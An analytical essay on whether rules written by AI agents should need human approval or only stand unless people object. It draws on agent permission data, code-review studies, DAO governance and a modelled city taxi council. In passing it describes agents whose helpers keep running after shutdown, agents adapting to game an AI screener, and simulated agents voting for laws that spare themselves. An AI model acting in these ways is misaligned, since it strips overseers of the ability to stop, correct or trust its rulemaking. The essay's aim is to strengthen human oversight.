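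Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan is the closest thing in these data to a rule, because it covers many later actions. The gap suggests that people still exercise judgment when they have fewer decisions to make and each one matters more. But a plan is also easy to reject, because the user can ask for a better one straight away. Many of the rejections were probably requests for amendments, which Parliament and Congress usually can't make to delegated rules.

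The general rules that users write themselves are less encouraging. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the tool run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Overall, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks switched off.

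Requiring approval too often can therefore lead people to bypass the requirement. Someone who would refuse a dangerous command if it were the only request of the day may, after thirty harmless ones, write a rule that allows it automatically. Legislators faced with many approval votes could similarly pass an Act that exempts a whole class of rules from approval.

### Experienced users

People also move from approving towards objecting as they get used to an agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a research summary Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the share at over 40% for people who have used it 750 times. Over the same range of experience, interruptions by users rose from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

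Experienced users may have learned to supervise better, checking fewer harmless steps and paying attention to the moments that matter. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something looks unusual. But some of the increase would happen anyway, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse a step when the agent asks and have to interrupt instead. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came in time, which was the controllers' main difficulty.

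*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted by The Greek Courier, points out that Claude Code originally asked for approval of everything by default, so some users may have changed the setting because they had always wanted it to act more independently and had now found out how to let it. The data would look the same whether users had come to trust the agent more or had learned how to change its settings.

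Meanwhile, agents were working for longer without a break. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The increase was steady across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic reversed the default for most individual and team subscribers. Safe actions now go ahead without asking the user, and the classifier blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, the tool goes back to asking. The company said in October that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that users check each action themselves when making high-stakes changes to systems a business relies on.

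This is management by exception with an added reviewer, similar to Taylor's assistant. The user can stay silent because that reviewer has already looked at the action. The results therefore don't show that silence alone works better than approval. A user who turned off approval requests and had no classifier would catch even fewer dangerous commands than the testers did.

### A company that doubled its output

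Code review resembles the review of delegated rules more than a permission request does, because the reviewer reads a finished text that will stay in force. A programmer submits a change to a company's software as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of changes each completed. The developers reached the target ten months later. By then, AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the total number of changes was 3.1 times its early 2025 level.

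The number of people reviewing changes grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

| Share of changes | Early in the study | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewers approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewer checked it | About 19% | About 84% |

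The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it silently, but it is unlikely that these reviewers could suddenly read twice as much with the same care.

By a rough calculation, the number of changes that received a written comment still rose by about two-thirds, because the total number of changes grew so much. People at the company did more careful reviewing in total than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code. A legislature that hired more staff to deal with rules written by AI could end up in the same position.

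Human review coverage at the company fell without anyone having to vote to abandon it. The decline began well before the company started sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the study. A formal approval requirement can remain in place while software gradually takes over the approving, and anyone who looked only at the number of approved changes would not notice.

Surprisingly, the code did not obviously get worse. If reviewers had been letting through many more mistakes, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share they undid stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the view that human review was preventing a disaster. But it covers a fairly short period, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss hidden defects,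 service failures and code that has become hard to maintain. Undoing a code change is also much easier than undoing the harm from a bad rule, since a driver who gave up work because of the new licence fee might not come back when the fee fell.

AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of a similar size by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output and less strain on reviewers.

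Studies of other projects generally point the same way, with one apparent contradiction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically eight percentage points lower for changes that did. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes that used AI and by 54% for the rest.

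Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four out of five AI agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people. Both findings can be true if AI-written changes are longer, as they were at He's company. A change with three times as much code and twice as many comments gets more discussion in total but less per line. Discussion per line is probably the better guide for anyone worried about a mistake in one particular line.

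The fall in comments on human-written code is harder to explain. Reviewers may have had less time for each change once AI increased the amount of code. Some changes that appeared human-written may also have involved AI, because the researchers could detect AI use only when it left a trace.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that members of open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing had their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Newcomers may have mostly used AI for small, safe changes. If they did not, the pattern is worrying, because one would expect their code to get the closest reading.

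### Objection windows run by software

Some online organisations have built an objection window into the software that carries out their decisions. People who own the organisation's digital tokens vote on proposals, and the software puts the result into effect without an official's signature. Nobody has the job of refusing to carry out a bad decision.

Lido, which pools cryptocurrency so that its owners can earn income from it, uses both defaults. In a full vote, a proposal needs a majority and yes votes from 5% of all Lido's governance tokens. In 2021, Lido introduced a separate procedure for routine business, called Easy Track, to spare token holders from constant voting. An Easy Track motion passes after 72 hours unless the owners of 0.5% of all governance tokens object.

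There are a billion tokens. A full vote needs 50 million in favour to pass, while five million are enough to stop an Easy Track motion. If the people paying attention in a quiet week own 30 million between them, they can't pass anything by a full vote, even if they all agree. Under Easy Track, motions pass unless enough token holders object, and this group can stop any motion with a sixth of its tokens. If the group owns only four million, it can't stop any motion by itself.

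The low threshold for objections makes it much easier to block a motion in Easy Track than a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Lido also limits what a motion can do. Only certain committees can start one, and a full vote must first have authorised that type of motion, for example payments to an approved recipient up to a fixed limit. Token holders approve the general rule, then let each use of it stand unless enough of them object. That seems a sensible way to divide their attention, but it means we can't learn much from Easy Track about how well silence works for general rules.

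A full vote doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the proposal. In May 2023, someone submitted a proposal to the token holders of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The author claimed that it worked the same way as an earlier proposal, but it contained an extra function. After the token holders approved it, the author used that function to replace the proposal's code with code that gave the author 1.2 million votes. Everyone else had about 700,000 between them, so the author controlled the organisation's decisions.

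The proposal had met every formal requirement for approval. Enough people had voted, and most had voted yes, apparently without anyone comparing the code with the description. An objection window would probably not have protected the voters either, because somebody would still have had to find the extra function before the deadline.

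## Which default would keep humans in control of rules written by AI agent bodies?

If AI agents write far more rules than people can read, neither default keeps people in control by itself. An approval requirement blocks nearly every harmful rule, as long as unread rules don't take effect, but it also blocks nearly every good one. An objection window lets almost everything through unless something directs reviewers to the rules they should check. A mixture looks better. It would require approval for rules whose effects nobody could reverse, use an objection window for the others, and limit how many rules the agents can adopt. The argument for it rests on arithmetic, a few small experiments and the legal record. As of late 2026, no group of AI agents was known to have the power to make rules that bind people.

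### Stopping, changing and undoing a rule

Human reviewers control a rule if they can stop it before it takes effect, change its text, and undo it afterwards. Suppose a city council lets a group of AI agents write the rules for the city's taxis, from licence fees to the records that dispatch software keeps. An approval requirement lets the council stop any rule by doing nothing, while an objection window lets it stop only the rules it notices before the window closes. Neither default lets the council amend a rule itself, for example by cutting a £120 fee to £100, but sending a rule back should take less time here than in Parliament, because agents can redraft it in minutes.

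Undoing a rule may be harder. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents that start other agents to help them. If someone shuts down the first agent, its helpers may carry on unseen. Repealing a taxi rule could likewise leave agents finishing work they had begun under it. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown order down the chain and giving each agent a time limit. They also want reviewers to have the authority to pause work, withdraw an agent's access and reverse its actions, because otherwise people could approve an agent's work without being able to intervene.

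### Agents that vote on their own laws

Agents have made binding rules in simulations. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five language-model agents a lake to fish for up to 12 rounds. An agent that couldn't get enough fish and couldn't cover the shortfall from savings dropped out for good. After each catch, the agents talked and could propose laws, written as short computer programs. Software tested each proposed law on a copy of the game and summarised its effects before the agents voted. Any law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round.

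In the main runs the agents proposed 2,171 laws and enacted 531. When fish were plentiful, no one starved in 75% of the groups with laws, compared with 52.5% of those without, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, making laws had no significant effect on survival.

The most useful result for designing a review came from replaying the vote on a single law that expelled a member. Agents approved the law 8% of the time when it would expel the member immediately and the test report named that member. They approved it 55% of the time when it would expel the member only in a later crisis, so the report showed no effects. Giving voters the full program didn't close the gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

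People might do better than these agents, but the pilots who overlooked changes they hadn't asked for give reason for doubt. A summary of what a taxi rule does on its first day is a poor guide to a clause that starts to matter in its second year. This is a problem under both defaults, but it is worse if an objection window closes before the clause has done anything. One remedy would be to reopen the window when a dormant clause first takes effect. People relying on the rule would have less certainty, but unlike the mining companies in Minnesota, they would know in advance what could reopen it.

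Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, studied the kinds of rules agents write. Six agents played one of three games, and every ten turns each could propose up to two rules for a majority vote. In 30 runs, no agent proposed a rule to punish non-contributors. The researchers compared these rules with ones found by automated search, a method that *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) sets out. In a game about paying into a shared pool, the search produced a rule that punished low contributors. Groups under the searched rules scored 0.472 on a measure of stability, against 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. But the searched rules couldn't adapt. When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, groups under the searched rules scored 0.477, against 0.536 for groups that wrote their own.

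Niranjani and colleagues think self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. All their agents ran on the same model, so this may not hold for agents in general. If it does, a city could reasonably let its agents write ordinary taxi rules, which need to change quickly as events do, but people should write the rules for policing the agents.

### Institutions on paper

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a much larger economy of agents with different owners. Five agents must sponsor a proposal, and 60% must take part in the vote. Software then checks the result against a budget and some foundational rules, turns it into a program and puts it into effect without human approval. Only people can change the foundational rules. A panel of at least five people can freeze operations or penalise an agent's owner, and software can also freeze suspicious work automatically.

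For everyday rules, this is an objection default with no deadline. People can intervene at any time, but a rule binds the agents as soon as the software installs it. Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with up to 1,000 agents, but according to Rehm they have reported no completed evaluation. Their design simulates the human panel, so even a good result couldn't show whether real people would keep up with the rules.

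In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) suggests something similar for agents that run heating and other services in buildings. Everyday rules, such as tariffs and comfort settings, would be easy to amend, and higher-order rules would be hard to amend. A separate physical model of the building would check each command and block any that broke the rules. Ghoroghi accepts that the model could be wrong, so somebody would have to audit it and hear appeals.

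Real communities of agents are simpler. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), the platform that hosts the agents sets their rules, so the rule-writer is normally a company. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) says a governed community of agents needs, among other things, membership, voting and a way to bring in a human, and argues that the standards agents use to communicate don't adequately provide for them.

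### Governments that draft with AI

AI is closer to real power in government offices, where it drafts rules that officials then issue. ProPublica obtained records of a US Department of Transportation plan to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. According to Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which republished the story, the department's general counsel said a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes and a complete one 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, adding that they were "flooding the zone". One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At 20 minutes per draft, an official could produce 30 first drafts in ten hours, the time the Senate may spend debating one objection.

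Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that even when AI writes the first draft, agencies must still publish most proposals, consider public comments and justify the final rule well enough to survive in court. But he also reports that the department expected AI to do 80% to 90% of the writing, and that staff feared they would only be proofreading. If the staff are right, an agency could follow every formal step while its officials exercised less and less judgment.

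Other agencies use AI for narrower jobs. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Center for Progressive Reform discusses how the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau use a tool called SweetREX in regulatory decisions. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that several agencies are using or testing AI on public comments, and that former officials warn courts could overturn the resulting rules.

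The legal scholar Bridget Dooling observes that agencies don't disclose which rules they drafted with AI and that AI-written text can pass undetected (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). A legislature would therefore struggle to enforce a law requiring its approval for every AI-written rule, and would do better to choose the default based on what a rule does.

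### A thousand rules a month

In the taxi example, say the agents adopt 1,000 rules a month, of which 50 are harmful. Council staff can read 50 rules a month, which they choose at random. They recognise 80% of the harmful rules they read and never mistake a good rule for a harmful one. On average, 2.5 of the rules they read are harmful, and they catch two of those.

| Arrangement | Harmful rules that take effect each month | Good rules that take effect | Good rules left waiting |
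|---|---|---|---|
| Objection window | 48 | 950 | 0 |
| Approval, with unread rules held back | 0.5 | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Approval, with unread rules waved through | 48 | 950 | 0 |
| Objection window, with complaints that bring 40 harmful rules to the staff | 18 | 950 | 0 |

An approval requirement gives either the best or the worst figure for harmful rules, depending on what happens to the rules nobody has read. The council would face intense pressure to approve them unread. After a year of holding them back, it would have 11,400 unread rules, which its staff would need 19 years to read even if the agents stopped writing new ones.

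In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites evidence that overloaded reviewers do worse work. When a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid. Naito also uses Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a machine without really controlling it. Approving rules without properly reviewing them is arguably worse than openly using an objection window, since the same 48 harmful rules take effect with a council official's signature on them.

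The unread rules contain 19 good rules for every harmful one, so holding them back is worthwhile only if a typical harmful rule does more damage than 19 good rules do good. A rule that lets driverless taxis ignore a brake fault probably does that much damage, but a licence fee set £5 too high probably doesn't. If half of the agents' rules were harmful, a typical harmful rule would only have to outweigh one good rule, so the decision depends heavily on how far the council can trust the agents.

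Hiring more staff helps less than one might hope. With twice as many readers, 46 harmful rules would still get past an objection window. Naito's model starts from the constraint that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The council would need 20 times its present staff just to read this month's rules, and doubling that larger staff would let it keep up for only another 2.6 years at that growth rate. Naito hasn't calibrated the model against real institutions, but extra staff would only delay overload whenever the work keeps growing steadily faster than hiring.

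Choosing which rules to read helps much more. If complaints lead the staff to read 40 of the 50 harmful rules, they catch 32. The eight they miss and the ten they never read take effect, for a total of 18. This assumes that complaints are unusually accurate, because the staff can read only ten harmless rules besides those 40. If people complained about 400 rules, including the same 40, the staff could read one in eight of them. They would catch four harmful rules and let 46 through.

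An AI screener could work as well as complaints if it flagged 40 harmful rules and wrongly flagged only about 1% of the good ones. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the staff would have nearly 90 flagged rules to choose from, and about 32 harmful ones would take effect. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the agents it checks, and that agents can adapt to what it rewards. These are good reasons to build the screener from a different model and keep its scores out of the agents' training.

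Complaints are much less useful under an approval requirement that holds unread rules back, because a harmful rule that nobody reads never takes effect. If the staff used 40 of their 50 reviews on harmful rules, they would wrongly approve eight of them and pass only ten good ones. They should instead read the rules that people most need.

The council would also have to check its assumptions. Reading rules at random is the best way to tell whether 5% of them are still harmful, so the council should reserve some reviews for this even if complaints are a better guide to individual rules. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by slipping known bad items into their queue. If the council used five reviews a month for these tests, after a year it would have 60 tests of its assumption that reviewers catch 80% of the harmful rules they read.

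### The best case for requiring approval

If approval is required, no new rule takes effect while the council is silent, whether its members are on holiday, overwhelmed, misled or cut off from the agents by a fault. A queue of 11,400 rules awaiting approval would also be hard to miss, whereas the 576 harmful rules that would take effect under an objection window in a year might go unnoticed among thousands of good ones.

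The best reply is that the council would approve too few safety fixes. Suppose ten of the 950 good rules each month repair something dangerous, such as that brake fault. If the council chose which rules to read at random, it would approve one of these repairs every two months. It could let the agents mark rules as urgent, but then the agents would decide what people read, and they might mark everything.

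A better answer is to copy Britain's made affirmative procedure for urgent rules, with a limit of, say, 28 days. This keeps the brake repair working while requiring somebody to read it. It works only if the staff can read all the urgent rules in time and the council could, in practice, undo them after 28 days. Some people outside the group of agents, such as the engineers who found the fault, should also be able to ask for urgent treatment.

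### The best case for relying on objections

With an objection window, good rules take effect immediately, and reviewers can learn from the results. Reviewers can't easily tell from a written rule whether a new system of taxi ranks will leave hospital patients waiting in the rain, but patients can tell them after a week. The council can concentrate on the rules that have upset people, where a small staff does the most good.

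Harmful rules would still do damage before the council cancelled them. Suppose complaints eventually expose every harmful rule that the staff missed, but it takes two months to notice and cancel each one. With 48 new harmful rules a month, the city would have about 96 in force at any time. Some harm would also outlast the rule that caused it. If the agents wrote a rule requiring dispatch software to publish drivers' medical records, cancelling it the next morning would not make the records private again.

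Complaints might also come from the wrong parties. Agents would quickly notice rules that affected them, but there's no reason to expect them to speak up for passengers. In Rehm's game, seven of the eight models were less willing to approve expulsion laws they had written when those laws turned out to apply to them. One model approved such laws 85% of the time when they applied to another agent and 3% of the time when they applied to itself. A council that relied on objections from agents would hear mostly about what was bad for agents, so it would also need an easy way for drivers and passengers to complain.

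### Approval for what nobody can undo

The two cases suggest dividing the rules by whether the council could reverse their effects. American law already divides court rules in a similar way, requiring an Act of Congress for rules on evidentiary privilege. Controversy prompted that requirement, but it also makes sense because a secret revealed in court can't become secret again.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 monthly rules are irreversible and two of those are harmful. If the council requires approval for all 40, its staff can read every one, and an average of 0.4 harmful ones get through, compared with 1.9 under a plain objection window with random reading. The staff can also review ten of the other 960 rules in response to complaints. If eight of those ten are harmful, the staff catch about six, and roughly 42 harmful but reversible rules still take effect.

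The total has barely fallen from 48, but the council has lost much less control, because it can still cancel nearly all the harmful rules in force. This works only if few rules are irreversible. If 200 a month were, 150 of them would join a queue every month, and the pressure to approve them without proper review would return. Some rules are also harder to reverse than others, so the council might require approval for any rule likely to drive people out of work.

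Changes to the review itself should need approval even when they look easy to reverse. If a rule shortened the objection window from 40 days to four and nobody noticed, the council would have less chance of catching each later rule, including one that shortened the window again. The US Supreme Court can't shorten the time Congress has to review its court rules, because an Act sets that time. Ruan and Zhang and Ghoroghi both protect their basic rules in a similar way.

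The protection should cover the reviewers' appointments, pay and access to information as well as the voting rules. The United States regained its veto over World Trade Organization rulings by leaving the appeals body without judges.

### Who sorts the rules

Someone other than the agents that wrote a rule should decide whether it is irreversible, because agents that want the rule to take effect have a reason to call it minor. Committees of Parliament did similar sorting for Britain's Brexit rules, though ministers could overrule them. A council dealing with AI agents should make the sorting decision final, since agents wouldn't face the embarrassment that a minister would for overruling it.

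Sorting rules takes time away from reading them. If reading a rule properly takes three hours, the staff spend 150 hours a month on their 50 rules. Sorting 1,000 rules at five minutes each would take 83 of those hours, leaving time to read only 22 rules. Naito describes the same dilemma. If people judge which items deserve attention, they use up the time they were trying to save, and if AI does it, its errors affect the selection.

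Naito counts features, such as a patent application's pages, claims and citations, instead of judging content. For the taxi rules, the council could list powers that always require approval, such as deleting records, releasing personal data, spending more than a fixed sum or changing the review process. Software could then check whether a rule used one of these powers without assessing whether the rule was wise.

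A fixed list will miss some things, and rule-writers may learn to stay just outside it, as Florida's agencies had reason to stay just below their cost threshold. Rule-writers could also divide a large change into smaller ones or adopt it when reviewers are busy. The council can reduce these risks by adding up the effects of related rules, as the REINS Act would require, and by reading a random sample of the rules that the software treats as minor. Any rule that the software can't classify should need approval.

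### Clocks, caps and expiry dates

Agents can work through nights and weekends, so an objection window that includes those hours could easily close before anyone at the council had seen the rule. The council could count only days when its reviewers are at work, much as Australia counts only days when parliament sits.

That deals with absence but not with overload. If staff can read 50 rules a month, they will read 50 a month whether each window lasts four working days or 40. A longer window mainly gives harm more time to appear and people more time to complain. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Applied to an objection window, this would stop the clock whenever staff fell too far behind, so the default would shift towards approval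 when silence was the weakest evidence that staff had read and accepted a rule. The council would also need to limit how long the clock could stay stopped for a safety repair, or slow staff could block the repair indefinitely.

A cap on the number of rules would change the results more than any deadline. If the agents could adopt only 50 rules a month, the staff would read them all, and it would hardly matter whether the rules needed approval or stood unless the council objected. If 5% were still harmful, an average of 0.5 harmful rules and 47.5 good ones would take effect under either default. Those are the same results as under an approval requirement that holds back unread rules, but there would be no queue. The agents would also have to decide which 50 rules mattered most, which should make the good ones more valuable than those in a random 50. If the agents instead submitted 50 harmful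 rules, the staff would still catch 40.

Legal precedents for a cap are weaker. The yearly deadline for US court rules gathers proposals into a batch but doesn't limit their number. Closer examples exist outside law-making. Naito reports that in 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, after AI-assisted writing helped increase the number of papers. The limit for taxi rules should apply to the whole group of agents, because a group could get around an individual limit by adding members. It should also count length and complexity, or the agents could pack 20 rules into one document.

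By Naito's own estimate, a scheme of this kind would postpone overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most simulations, the benefit disappeared if the effect wore off within about six years. The cap would also stop about 900 good rules a month, many of which the city might want. The cap therefore makes most sense for rules that need a person's attention, with a separate, much larger allowance for routine rules within limits the council has already approved, as Lido does with payments.

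Expiry dates limit how much damage can build up. If every rule lapsed after a year, the city would never have more than about 576 unnoticed harmful rules, whereas without expiry the number would rise by 48 a month. The council would have to decide renewals itself, because agents that could renew their own rules would presumably renew all of them. It would also need something like Australia's six-month ban on remaking a cancelled rule, or the agents could readopt the same text the next day.

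But 950 good rules would expire every month as well, and the staff could examine only 50. A year later, the council would again have to choose between letting rules wait and approving them unexamined, though with better evidence about how each rule had worked. Expiry would be more manageable if it applied only to trial schemes and urgent rules.

Expiry could also put the council in the position of Oregon's school voters. If the brake rule was about to lapse with nothing to replace it, the council might accept a much worse rule from the agents. When a rule that affects safety expires, the law should bring back the last version that people approved.
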